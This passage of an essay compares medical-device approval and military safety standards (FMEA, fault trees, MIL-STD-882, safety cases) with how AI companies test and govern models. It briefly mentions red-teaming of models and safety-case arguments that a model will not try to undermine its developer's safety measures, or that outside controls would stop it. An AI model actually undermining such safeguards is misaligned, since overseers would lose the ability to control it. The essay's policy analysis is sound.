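Flow Neuroscience, a Swedish company, kept the medical claim. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) lists its headset under the generic name "cranial electrotherapy stimulator to treat depression" and dates the approval to 8 December 2025. Psychiatric Times' *FDA Approves First At-Home Brain Stimulation Device for Treatment of Depression* (2025) reports that the main evidence was a trial called Empower, which gave 174 people with depression either real or sham stimulation at home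 for ten weeks. Scores on a standard depression scale fell by about 9 points with real stimulation and 7 with the sham. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approves First Home-Use Headset to Treat Depression in US* (2025) reports that Americans will need a prescription, whereas Europeans have been able to buy the headset directly since 2020.

The foc.us headset reached gamers without a comparable test. In *"Unfocus" on foc.us*, Steenbergen, Sellaro and colleagues (2015) later gave 24 healthy young volunteers real and sham stimulation with the headset and tested their working memory. The volunteers were less accurate with real stimulation at spotting when an item in a sequence matched one from a few steps earlier. This small study covered one headset and one kind of task, so it is weak evidence about consumer stimulators in general. But a company seeking approval for a medical claim would have had to test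 for such effects before selling the product.

The laboratory safety record may not apply to home use. By 2015 researchers had stimulated the brains of about 10,000 people without reporting a serious injury. But they had controlled the dose and the number of sessions, while a gamer can use a headset every day for years.

### The electrocardiogram on the wrist

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. The first practical machine, which Willem Einthoven built in the early 1900s, weighed about 270 kilograms and took five people to operate. A modern hospital ECG uses ten electrodes to record the heart from twelve angles. The Apple Watch records it from one angle, using an electrode against the wrist and another that the wearer touches with the other hand. That is enough to recognise atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, but the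 watch cannot detect a heart attack.

In September 2018 the FDA authorised two features for the Apple Watch. One is the ECG, which the wearer has to start. The other uses a light sensor to check the pulse in the background and notifies the wearer if it seems irregular. Both were medical devices because Apple said they could detect signs of a disease.

Apple tested the ECG on about 600 people. The software could not classify about one recording in eight. In the rest, it recognised atrial fibrillation in 98.3 per cent of the people who had it, and a normal rhythm in 99.6 per cent of those who had one. The FDA restricted the feature to adults aged 22 or over and required Apple to tell users not to act on a result without consulting a doctor.

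No earlier device was close enough to Apple's watch for a direct comparison, so the FDA created a new category with its own requirements, including clinical testing. Samsung and Fitbit then got their watches cleared in 2020 by showing that they were similar to Apple's. Bikson and colleagues explain that the FDA waits for a company to apply before it writes such a category. The first successful applicant therefore has an unusual influence on what its competitors must prove.

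The Apple Heart Study tested the watch's pulse notification, not the ECG. Apple funded the study, and researchers at Stanford University ran it and published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. They used an app to recruit American adults who owned an iPhone and an Apple Watch and said they had never had atrial fibrillation. Anyone who received a notification could talk to a doctor by video, and most of those who did were sent an ECG patch to wear for up to a week as an independent check on the watch.

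| Stage of the study | People |
|---|---|
| Joined | 419,297 |
| Received a notification of an irregular pulse | 2,161 |
| Received a patch in the post | 658 |
| Returned a patch with a usable recording | 450 |
| Had atrial fibrillation on the patch | 153 |

Of the 450 people who wore the patch, only 34 per cent had atrial fibrillation while wearing it. The other notifications were not necessarily false alarms, because atrial fibrillation can come and go and people usually put the patch on days after the notification. A better measure comes from the 86 people who received another notification while wearing the patch, of whom 72 (84 per cent) had atrial fibrillation at that moment.

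As is usual in medical research, the researchers compared the watch with an established method and reported how many people dropped out at each stage. But the study has serious limits. Only about a fifth of the people who received a notification returned a usable patch, and they may have differed from the rest. People who received no notification did not get a patch, so nobody knows how many cases the watch missed. About half the participants were under 40, an age at which atrial fibrillation is rare, and only 6 per cent were 65 or over.

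The study also had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the notifications prevented strokes. LOOP, a Danish trial, suggests that finding more atrial fibrillation may not be enough to prevent them. Doctors implanted heart monitors in some of about 6,000 people aged 70 to 90 who were at risk of a stroke. They found about three times as much atrial fibrillation in the monitored group as in the others. In the monitored group, 4.5 per cent had a stroke or similar blockage, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

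The timing was also looser than for a new drug. The FDA authorised the notification after seeing early data on 226 participants, more than a year before the full results appeared.

### The role of the medical claim

| Product | Did the maker claim to detect or treat a disease? | What did the maker have to show before selling it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shoe-fitting fluoroscope, 1920s | No, although it advertised "foot health" | Nothing |
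| foc.us gaming headset, United States, 2013 | No | No evidence that it worked |
| Flow headset, United States, 2025 | Yes, depression | Safety and effectiveness |
| Apple Watch ECG, United States, 2018 | Yes, atrial fibrillation | Accuracy in a clinical study |
| Apple Watch blood oxygen reading, United States, 2020 | No | No evidence of accuracy for medical use |

The cases suggest that medical standards continue to apply to a technology when the consumer product still makes a medical claim, and tend not to apply when it does not. The two Apple features offer the clearest comparison because the company, the watch and the customers were the same. Apple sold the blood oxygen reading for fitness and wellness and did not seek FDA clearance, although hospital oximeters need it. OpenAI made the same kind of choice with ChatGPT Health.

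But companies choose their claims, and they probably make medical ones when they already expect good evidence. Product quality may therefore explain some of the difference in testing. It is less convincing as a full explanation, because Flow's headset used much the same technology as the gaming company's.

The fluoroscope also shows that making a health claim does not by itself force a seller to produce evidence. Shops spent decades telling parents that X-rays protected their children's feet, and no regulator made them prove it. Health claims matter today because Congress later gave the FDA the power to demand evidence for them.

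### Europe's rule for brain stimulators

The European Union is a counterexample to the condition. Its Medical Device Regulation, in force since 2021, covers certain products with no medical purpose, including brain stimulators, because they carry the same risks as their medical equivalents. In December 2022 the European Commission put non-medical brain stimulators in Class III, the highest risk class. Their makers must now run clinical investigations, with very few exceptions. A European company therefore cannot avoid medical device law by changing its claim for a brain stimulator from "treats depression" to "sharpens your focus".

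The change would put the headset in a stricter class than stimulators for patients, which remain in Class IIa or IIb. One argument for this is that a patient with depression may accept some risk in return for treatment, but a gamer gets no medical benefit to offset it. The EU rules accordingly allow non-medical products to carry only risks whose effects are temporary and need no medical treatment, unless the maker can justify an exception.

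Rethwilm, Litschel and colleagues (2026), in *From speculation to regulation*, object that this threshold ignores probability, so that even an extremely rare lasting injury could rule a product out. They also traced the sources of the Commission's evidence. Six member states had supported their request for the change with five publications, none of which was a safety study. *The regulation of cognitive enhancement devices* (Maslen, Douglas and colleagues, 2014), a work of ethics and law, proposed extending medical device rules to products for enhancing the mind. The Commission's regulation lists twelve side effects in almost the same order as that paper and a companion paper. The five publications linked only five of the twelve effects to the kind of stimulator that the regulation covers. Most of the others concerned different techniques, such as training people to control their own brain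 activity.

The list reappears in nearly the same order, which is unusually good evidence that the proposal to apply medical rules to consumer products reached the law through a document. Medical standards can therefore spread to a consumer product when lawmakers name it, even if its maker never claims a medical use. American law mostly makes these rules depend on what the maker claims, so a maker can avoid them by describing the product differently.

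The EU carried over medicine's approval process without its usual standards of evidence. After a complaint to the European Ombudsman, a scientific committee reviewed 907 sources and found in a preliminary opinion that brain stimulation was generally safe within established protocols, though the committee was uncertain about frequent long-term use. Rethwilm and colleagues want looser rules, from which their field stands to benefit, but the review supports their main criticism of the evidence. The rule has also affected medicine. When one ethics committee saw the list of side effects, it suspended its decisions on all brain stimulation research, including studies of devices for patients.

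## Military safety standards and their civilian descendants

Engineering safety methods can be traced through handbooks and standards, which carry dates and often list the documents they replace. A similar record exists behind the European Commission's list of side effects. The methods spread from American missiles and spacecraft to cars, airliners and nuclear power stations, and AI companies now use some of the same vocabulary.

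### Failure modes analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis works upwards from small faults. An engineer lists a machine's parts, writes down each way a part could fail, and traces the consequences. For example, a worn rubber seal in an aircraft's brakes could let fluid leak from one channel to another. The left wheel would stop braking, and the aircraft could veer across the runway. The engineer might respond by adding a second, independent hydraulic channel.

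Many versions also give each failure a number, so that engineers can deal with the worst ones first:

criticality = failure rate of the part × share of its failures that take this form × chance that this form causes the harm × hours of operation

Suppose a relay, an electrical switch, fails twice in a million hours. In a 1991 catalogue of component failures, 55 per cent of relay failures were failures to trip when required. If half of those would cause a crash, the criticality over 1,000 hours is 0.000002 × 0.55 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 0.00055, which is about one crash in 1,800 such periods. The calculation is possible only because somebody recorded how a large number of relays failed.

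Most histories trace failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to MIL-P-1629, a US military procedure dated 9 November 1949, but the evidence for this origin is thin. The cover of MIL-STD-1629A, the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), lists predecessors from 1974 and 1977 but none from 1949. The Pentagon-sponsored Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993) credits the method to NASA. In *History of FMEA*, a thread on a forum for quality engineers, Jimmy123 asked who had ever seen the 1949 document, and nobody produced a copy. Old procedures do go missing, so this doesn't show that the story is false.

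The later steps are much clearer. NASA issued a procedure for the Apollo programme in 1966. SAE International's *Design Analysis Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1967) then gave civil aerospace its own. By the mid-1970s, published proposals or guides covered the method's use on offshore drilling, wastewater plants and the protection systems of nuclear power stations. Ford brought it into the car industry in the 1970s, after fires in its Pinto model, and extended it from designs to factory processes. American carmakers published a shared version in 1993. Since 2016, an international quality standard has required car suppliers to have a documented process for it.

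Carmakers kept the procedure but changed how it ranked failures. They scored each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the three scores. A fatal fault that scores 10, 2 and 5 and a trivial one that scores 2, 10 and 5 therefore rank equally, at 100. In 2019 American and German carmakers replaced the multiplication with a priority table that gives more weight to severity.

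The Reliability Analysis Center called the procedures in MIL-STD-1629A the most widely accepted in military and commercial industry. The Department of Defense cancelled the standard in 1998 without replacing it, but many engineers kept using it, as the theory of increasing returns would predict.

### Fault trees

A fault tree works in the opposite direction. The engineer starts with one event that must not happen, such as an accidental missile launch, and works down through the combinations of faults that could cause it.

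According to a history by Ericson (1999), H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in about 1961 for the US Air Force, which wanted to evaluate the launch controls of its Minuteman nuclear missile. David Haasl of Boeing recognised the technique's value in 1963, and from 1964 Boeing applied it to the whole missile. The company then adapted it for aircraft. *Fault Tree for Safety*, a Boeing guide for its managers and engineers, mentions a planned supersonic airliner and other commercial aircraft.

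The arithmetic depends on how the faults combine. One of Boeing's examples is a component with a safety monitor that should catch its failures. Suppose the component fails on one flight in 1,000 and the monitor on one in 100. An accident requires both to fail, so the engineer joins them with an "AND" gate and multiplies, which gives one flight in 100,000. If a separate fault could cause the same accident on two flights in 100,000, the engineer uses an "OR" gate and adds the two probabilities, which gives about three in 100,000. Multiplying assumes that the failures are independent, so if a single power surge could disable both the component and its monitor, the true risk could be many times higher.

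Haasl also took the method into nuclear power. From 1975 he helped teach it to more than 200 staff and contractors of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the civilian regulator. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg et al., 1981) turned the course into a textbook for the regulator. Haasl was one of its four authors and had also worked on the missile, which makes the influence unusually easy to trace. Civil engineers also adopted fault trees. In 1986 a researcher at Ohio State University combined them with fuzzy sets, a mathematical way of handling vague judgements, to assess how structures perform.

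### MIL-STD-882 and one hazard of a targeting system

Neither method specifies who decides that a remaining risk is acceptable. The US armed forces use MIL-STD-882, which they first issued in 1969, to settle this. The current version is the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012). AcqNotes' defence purchasing reference page, *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, lists an amendment from September 2023.

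The standard sorts hazards into four levels of severity. A hazard is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability or put three or more people in hospital. The two lower levels cover lesser injuries and losses. A matrix then combines severity with probability:

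| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* gives the example of a targeting model that was trained on images of forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The matrix can be applied to this example, though the probabilities below are invented.

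1. The engineers describe the hazard. The model labels a civilian lorry as a missile launcher, and an operator who trusts the label orders a strike.
2. They rate its severity. People could die, so the hazard is catastrophic. One death and a thousand deaths fall in the same category.
3. They estimate its probability. Suppose they expect the error to happen at some time in the system's life, which makes it "occasional".
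4. They look up the combination in the matrix. The risk is high.
5. They try to reduce it, starting with the most effective kind of measure. The best option is a design without the hazard, for example one that does not use the model to identify targets. Failing that, they could retrain it on desert images, add a lock that disables it in untested terrain, or display a warning when it is unsure. Training the operators comes last, and for a catastrophic hazard the engineers should avoid relying on training and written procedures alone.
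6. They test whether the measures worked. If the error is now "remote", the risk falls to serious. If it is "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million, the risk is still medium.
7. An official accepts the remaining risk in writing. Under the purchasing rules in force when the standard came out, a high risk went to the head of acquisition for the whole service, a serious one to the executive in charge of a group of programmes, and a medium one to the programme's own manager. A representative of the users also had to agree to any serious or high risk.

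The timing of the last step, risk acceptance, has changed. Under the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety*, issued in 2000, an official accepted the risk that remained after engineers had done what they could. According to slides from NDIA, a defence industry association, the department decided in March 2007 that an official must accept a risk before the programme exposes anyone to it.

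Step 3 is the hardest for AI. An error rate that looks small in testing can produce frequent errors in use. A model that mislabels one vehicle in 10,000 makes a mistake every ten days on average if it examines 1,000 vehicles a day, and every two days if it examines 5,000. An error rate measured in a forest may also fail to predict the rate in a desert.

The Department of Defense had already recognised part of this problem with ordinary software, whose chance of failure "cannot be based on historical data". For software, the standard therefore replaces probability with the amount of control the program has. If the hazard is catastrophic and the program acts with no one able to intervene, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If the program only gives an operator information for a decision, they may skip analysing the design and code.

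If an operator approves almost every suggestion a targeting tool makes, the tool has nearly as much control as if it acted alone, even though having a human operator seems to place it in the second group. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, lists excessive trust by operators among the ways AI systems fail. Analysing the code would not help much, because a neural network's behaviour comes mainly from the numbers it learned in training.

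Green notes that MIL-STD-882E, the military's main hazard standard, contains no guidance on AI, and quotes the cover letter of a 2021 draft successor, which called the existing guidance "woefully lacking". DeLuca reported in a 2024 presentation that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The Department of the Air Force's safety instruction of 1 May 2026, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, still refers to the 2012 version. Civilian AI developers who wanted to copy the standard would find nothing in it written for their technology.

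### How safe is safe enough?

MIL-STD-882E defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate official is willing to accept, and it sets no maximum number of deaths. In 1969 the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr looked to people's behaviour for a more general answer to the question "How safe is safe enough?" He estimated that they accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from things they can't easily avoid, such as the electricity supply.

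In 1981 Starr paired his upper bound for nuclear power, a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 per person, with a much stricter design target of 1 in 100 million. In a population of a million, the target would allow about one death a century. (The passage that Khlaaf and West quote also expresses the target as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, which is ten times too high.)

In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose a figure between Starr's limits. Its goal was that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident of any kind. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000, so the goal allowed an added risk of about 5 in 10 million a year.

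Civil aviation derived its own safety limit from airline accidents. Regulators started from a record of roughly one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of these to faults in aircraft systems. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic faults and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each fault a limit of one in a billion per flight hour. To show that an airliner meets this limit, designers use fault trees, a method first developed for a missile.

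Khlaaf and West report that Starr thought engineers in a democracy should estimate risks and let others choose the limit. He also distinguished two ways of valuing harm. An organisation that counts only total losses will treat one person disabled for a year as equal to 365 people disabled for a day each, whereas most individuals would consider the first much worse. Starr believed that armies and autocratic governments lean towards counting totals, while democracies combine both approaches. If he was right, civilians have good reason to adopt a military method for finding hazards without adopting the military's tolerance for them.

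### Descent and accident rates

The documents show that civilian engineers inherited methods from military and space programmes, but they are much weaker evidence that the methods prevented accidents. Boeing reported that the Air Force rated Minuteman the "safest" long-range missile in its inventory, and Boeing gave fault trees some of the credit. But Boeing was one of the missile's main contractors and had an interest in the method's reputation. Even without fault trees, Minuteman would probably have been safer than older missiles, because it burned solid fuel instead of the dangerous liquids they used.

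Civil flying has become far safer since SAE published its procedure in 1967, but over the same decades airlines also gained more reliable engines, better radar and realistic flight simulators for training pilots. A fair test of a safety method would compare similar products whose makers adopted it at different times. Even this could mislead, because companies tend to adopt safety methods after a disaster, as Ford did, and usually change many other things at once. An unusually bad accident record also tends to improve whatever the company does.

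### Safety cases and red-teaming in AI companies

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use and setting. The practice developed as much through British civilian regulation as through defence. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators of offshore platforms to submit a safety case to a regulator. The Ministry of Defence also requires safety cases for military aircraft.

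A traditional safety case starts from an existing limit. Suppose the rules require an emergency shutdown system to fail less than once per 1,000 times it is needed. The operator has to show, with hazard analyses and test results, that the system meets this limit in the plant where it will run. A regulator or other responsible official then decides whether the argument is good enough.

A safety case does not guarantee safety. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

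AI companies use the term "safety case" more loosely. Khlaaf and West examined company frameworks published up to April 2025. Google DeepMind's included a step called "safety cases with red-team validation", in which the company used a safety case to help choose a target for how well its safeguards should resist attack, whereas a traditional safety case starts with the target. Anthropic wrote of an "affirmative case" that a model would not try to undermine the company's safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe, but it gave no probability for either outcome and did not define "catastrophe".

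In September 2025 Google DeepMind moved closer to the older meaning of "safety case". It said it would review a safety case before releasing any model that had reached one of its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and before some large internal uses. The review must show that the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level, but no outside body has set that level, and the company judges whether the model meets it.

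Red-teaming comes from military exercises in which some participants play the enemy. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to see whether its staff can detect it and respond. The exercise tests people and procedures as well as machines. In AI, the term usually means trying to get harmful answers out of a model so that its makers can improve its safeguards. Khlaaf and West think "stress-testing" would be a better name, and they object that testers often judge harm without a particular use in mind.

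This criticism applies to some company practices more than others. In October 2024 Anthropic required red-teaming for models that could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. The testers had to show that attackers with realistic access and resources would be very unlikely to get such help consistently. This requirement specifies an adversary and a harm, as a military exercise would. Like most military red-teaming, it has no numerical limit.

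### Khlaaf and West's argument

Khlaaf and West see these changes of meaning as part of a larger problem they call "safety revisionism". They point out that no public body has decided how much harm from AI is acceptable. AI companies have instead relied on their own judgements and described these in the language of safety engineering. A military official who reads that a model has a "safety case" may therefore assume that it has met a standard that nobody has applied to it.

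They also argue that general tests cannot show that a model is safe for a specific job. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than vehicles in general. Similarly, a model's score on a set of puzzles is poor evidence that it can select targets. They cite an Israeli algorithm that estimated how many civilians were in an area by counting mobile phones, without accounting for phones that were switched off or children who didn't have one.

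The US Department of Defense could have applied its older methods when it set up Task Force Lima to study generative AI. According to Khlaaf and West, the task force instead evaluated general capabilities, and a unit devoted to "rapid user-centric experimentation" later replaced it. They fear that such uses of generative AI will make poor performance seem normal and set a low standard for policing, energy and border control.

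They are largely right about the missing thresholds, but they make the older system sound stricter and more democratic than it was. They say MIL-STD-882 defines thresholds for acceptable risk, although it leaves the final decision to an official. Starr, whom they treat as a model, was himself an engineer proposing a number, and he had founded a research institute that the electricity industry paid for.

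Their prediction about civilian standards has the least support. They say only that lax military use "may" set a precedent. Their one source for the claim that military standards shape civilian ones is a 2018 presentation about NATO's use of civil standards, and its title suggests influence in the opposite direction. Failure modes analysis and fault trees are better evidence for that claim, since both methods spread from high-stakes programmes to civilian industry. But regulators of nuclear power and aviation set their own limits on deaths. If AI follows the same pattern, civilians are more likely to inherit weak testing methods than a military tolerance for casualties. For example, a police force might buy a system that an army already uses and accept the army's test report as proof that it works.

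### Systems without a fixed purpose

Researchers who adapt safety cases to AI reply that the older methods do not fit general-purpose models, and the founding texts of those methods give them some support. Boeing told its engineers to measure safety for a specific time and type of activity, and recommended the operating history of similar systems as the best source of failure rates. Vesely and colleagues wrote that a system "must have some purpose". A chatbot that drafts poems, computer code and medical letters has no single purpose, and its makers often replace it within months, before anyone can collect much data on its failures.

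These researchers therefore look for other kinds of evidence. In 2024 Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen set out several arguments a developer could make: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe even if it tries, that outside controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. The first argument does not require a failure rate. If skilled testers with every advantage cannot get useful help with a weapon from a model, it matters less how often ordinary users will ask. But this argument does not carry over to a more capable model.

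The reply is a reason for developers to use different evidence, but not a reason to exempt them from limits. Serious reactor accidents were also too rare for regulators to measure their rate by counting, yet regulators set a goal and asked engineers to estimate whether a plant would meet it. The estimates were uncertain and relied on failure records for pumps and valves, which have no real equivalent in a neural network. But a public limit at least lets outsiders argue about whether a company has met it.

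The missing purpose is less of a problem for users of a general-purpose model, because they usually have a definite job for it. A hospital that uses one to summarise patients' notes can list the ways a summary could go wrong, such as leaving out an allergy, and test for each of them. Khlaaf and West accept this kind of adaptation, and in 2022 Khlaaf and several OpenAI researchers published a method of hazard analysis for models that write computer code. The company that releases the model has a harder task. It can't list every job its customers will find, so its safety argument has to address the worst things anyone could do with the model.

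Failure statistics could improve if organisations had to report what goes wrong. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, from the law firm Wiley, describes a draft programme under which military staff and contractors would report cases where an AI system caused unintended harm, could foreseeably have done so, or operated outside its approved limits. Engineers could then estimate the next targeting model's errors from how earlier models performed in the field. Civilian engineers would benefit only if the department published the reports.

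## Medical approval as a model for general-purpose AI

AI companies judge for themselves whether their safety cases are good enough. In the United States, the maker of a new heart valve needs the FDA's approval before selling it. Several writers have proposed giving a public agency the same power over the most capable AI models. The FDA has also been reviewing AI products for decades, so its record offers some evidence of how well approval works for AI.

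### How a device reaches the American market

Since 1976 the FDA has sorted medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple products such as elastic bandages, most of which need no review before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, including most medical AI software. Class III covers devices that keep people alive or could seriously injure them, such as pacemakers. The evidence a maker must provide depends on the device's class and on whether anyone already sells something similar.

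| Route | Typical device | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Class III | The device is safe and effective, normally with evidence from clinical trials |
| De Novo | A new kind of device with low or moderate risk | The device is safe and effective under a set of requirements that will also bind later devices of its kind |
| 510(k) | Class II, similar to a device already on sale | The device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one |

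Apple's electrocardiogram took the De Novo route, and Samsung's and Fitbit's later took the 510(k) route, which is by far the most common for AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 AI devices that reached the market between 1995 and 2023. Of these, 668 used 510(k), 20 used De Novo and 3 used premarket approval.

Because a 510(k) compares a device with an earlier one, small losses can add up. Suppose one program finds 95 per cent of strokes on brain scans and a competitor's finds 93 per cent, which is close enough to count as equivalent. If each later maker compares its product only with the one before and loses another two points, the sixth program finds 85 per cent, even though no single comparison would have looked alarming. This need not happen, because makers have commercial reasons to improve and reviewers can ask for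 more evidence, but the comparison alone does not prevent it.

Software also changes after it goes on sale, and a significant change normally requires a new submission. To avoid repeated reviews, a maker can include a predetermined change control plan in the original submission. The plan lists the expected changes, the tests for each and the results the new version must achieve. For example, a company might plan to retrain its stroke program on images from a new brand of scanner, and promise to release the update only if it still finds 94 per cent of strokes in a fixed set of scans. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the first such plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

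Once a device is on sale, its maker must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA, and the agency can order a recall. Reporting depends on somebody noticing the problem, and a radiologist whose software misses a tumour may never learn that it was there. The trade magazine 24x7 reported that the American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to update its reporting system to capture problems specific to AI, such as unstable algorithms.

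### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by a Canadian state-owned company. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, several of whom died. Earlier machines in the series had hardware interlocks that stopped the beam if the settings were unsafe. The company left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

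Two of the accidents happened in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The screen showed the correction, but part of the program did not register the change, so the machine fired the much stronger beam meant for X-rays without the metal target that normally absorbs most of it. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's standard 1993 account describes the same software error in the older Therac-20, where it had injured nobody because the interlocks stopped the beam.

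The Therac-25 reached American hospitals through the 510(k) process because it was similar to machines already in use. The review did not catch the danger of the main difference, which was its missing interlocks. The manufacturer had also used a fault tree to estimate the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, but that figure apparently covered only hardware faults.

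Several reforms followed. In 1990 Congress first required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries involving devices. The FDA issued guidance on reviewing software in 1991, and its later quality rules required makers to control how they design it. Under IEC 62304, the international standard for medical software published in 2006, makers must assume that their software will fail and match the care they take in developing it to the worst injury a failure could cause. This rules out the kind of reasoning used in the Therac-25's fault tree.

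The accidents were only one reason for these changes, and IEC 62304 took much of its structure from general software engineering. The standard governs how people write and test software, starting from a list of what the program should do. That helps with an error like the one in Tyler, which programmers could find and correct, but a neural network that misses a tumour may have no faulty line of code.

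### How well approval has worked for AI

FDA authorisation does not usually mean that an AI device has been shown to improve patients' health. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) combined the FDA's list with a catalogue from the American College of Radiology and removed duplicates. They then used software to search the FDA's 510(k) summaries for registration numbers from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials, and looked for related publications. Reviewers checked the trials by hand.

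| Evidence found by December 2025 | Devices |
|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 |
| Results posted on the register | 12 |
| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 |
| Tested mainly on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission | 3 |

Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials. In 28, the main measure was accuracy or another proxy for patient benefit. Radiology had 1,059 of the devices but only 3 of the trials.

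The study probably missed some good evidence, because its method found a registered trial only if a 510(k) summary gave the trial's number. Its breakdown by location includes no trial held entirely in one country outside the United States, so it seems to leave out MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial of AI in breast screening with more than 100,000 women, which it cites elsewhere. The study also describes all 34 trials as prospective, meaning researchers planned them before collecting the data, but its table lists four as retrospective.

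A low count is also less worrying for some products than for others. Software that sharpens a scan hardly needs a trial that measures deaths. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not sort the devices by risk or compare them with devices that do not use AI. Weak evidence is an old problem with the 510(k) route. In the 2000s the FDA used it to clear a metal hip implant that DePuy recalled in 2010 because too many patients needed further surgery.

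Even so, other counts support the same conclusion. In the study of 691 devices, the FDA's summaries described some kind of study for 368, but only 6 of those were randomised trials. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 22.8 per cent of the devices in its field had no reported clinical testing. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA has acknowledged that tests on old data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing clinic. The difference between test results and performance in the clinic can be large, as it was for Epic's sepsis tool.

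Anyone who proposes an FDA for AI should therefore say which approval route they mean. Companies that release a new model every few months would probably prefer something like a 510(k), which would judge each model by its similarity to the last. But the main danger of a new model may come from abilities its predecessor lacked, just as the danger of the Therac-25 came from what its makers had changed.

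### The proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Interest in copying the FDA was strongest in 2023 and 2024. In December 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published *Safe before sale*, which recommended approval points during the development and release of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. Developers would have to prove to a regulator that a model was safe, and the regulator could inspect it before and after release.

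The AI Now Institute was more cautious in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It valued the FDA's control over market entry partly because this forces companies to produce information that would not otherwise exist. But it observed that the FDA relies on doctors, insurers and whistleblowers to catch what its reviewers miss, and that nobody has agreed what it means for a general-purpose model to be effective. A blood pressure drug, by contrast, can be judged by whether it lowers blood pressure. *Certified Safe* (2024) was more favourable to approval and set out steps that governments should take first.

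The most searching criticism came from Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell of Harvard University. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system in which the government licenses a product at least partly on the results of required experiments. They identify four ways in which the most advanced AI models fit it badly:

- The product is hard to define. A pill has a fixed formula, but customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after its release.
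- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the harms, a condition economists call Knightian uncertainty. A drug trial works because its participants resemble future patients, and there is no similar sample of future cyberattacks.
- The harms may spread. A bad drug mostly injures the people who take it, but a model could help one user to injure thousands of others.
- Many organisations share the work. One company may train a model, a second adapt it and a third sell it to the public, which makes it unclear who should hold the licence.

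Medical regulators partly address the problems of the product and the shared work by approving a finished device for a stated use and holding its maker responsible. This approach would suit a program that summarises hospital notes, but it would not help with the release of a chatbot that people use for thousands of purposes.

Rare harms can be harder to manage in AI than in medicine. Drug trials miss them too. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a three in four chance of including no cases. Regulators therefore monitor drugs after approval and withdraw those that prove dangerous. Developers cannot withdraw a model whose files anyone can download, and even where withdrawal is possible, it may come too late for a harm that is both sudden and widespread.

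Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval later. They think governments can learn from other kinds of AI regulation and that better tests could remove some of the difficulties. The FDA's powers also grew in stages. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people, Congress required evidence that new drugs were safe. It did not require evidence that they worked until 1962.

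### What current rules have taken from medicine

The main laws on general-purpose AI adopted since then require companies to test and report, but not to get approval before release. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The US Department of Commerce has tested some models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies. Britain's AI Security Institute does the same, and no British statute requires a developer to submit a model for testing or act on the results.

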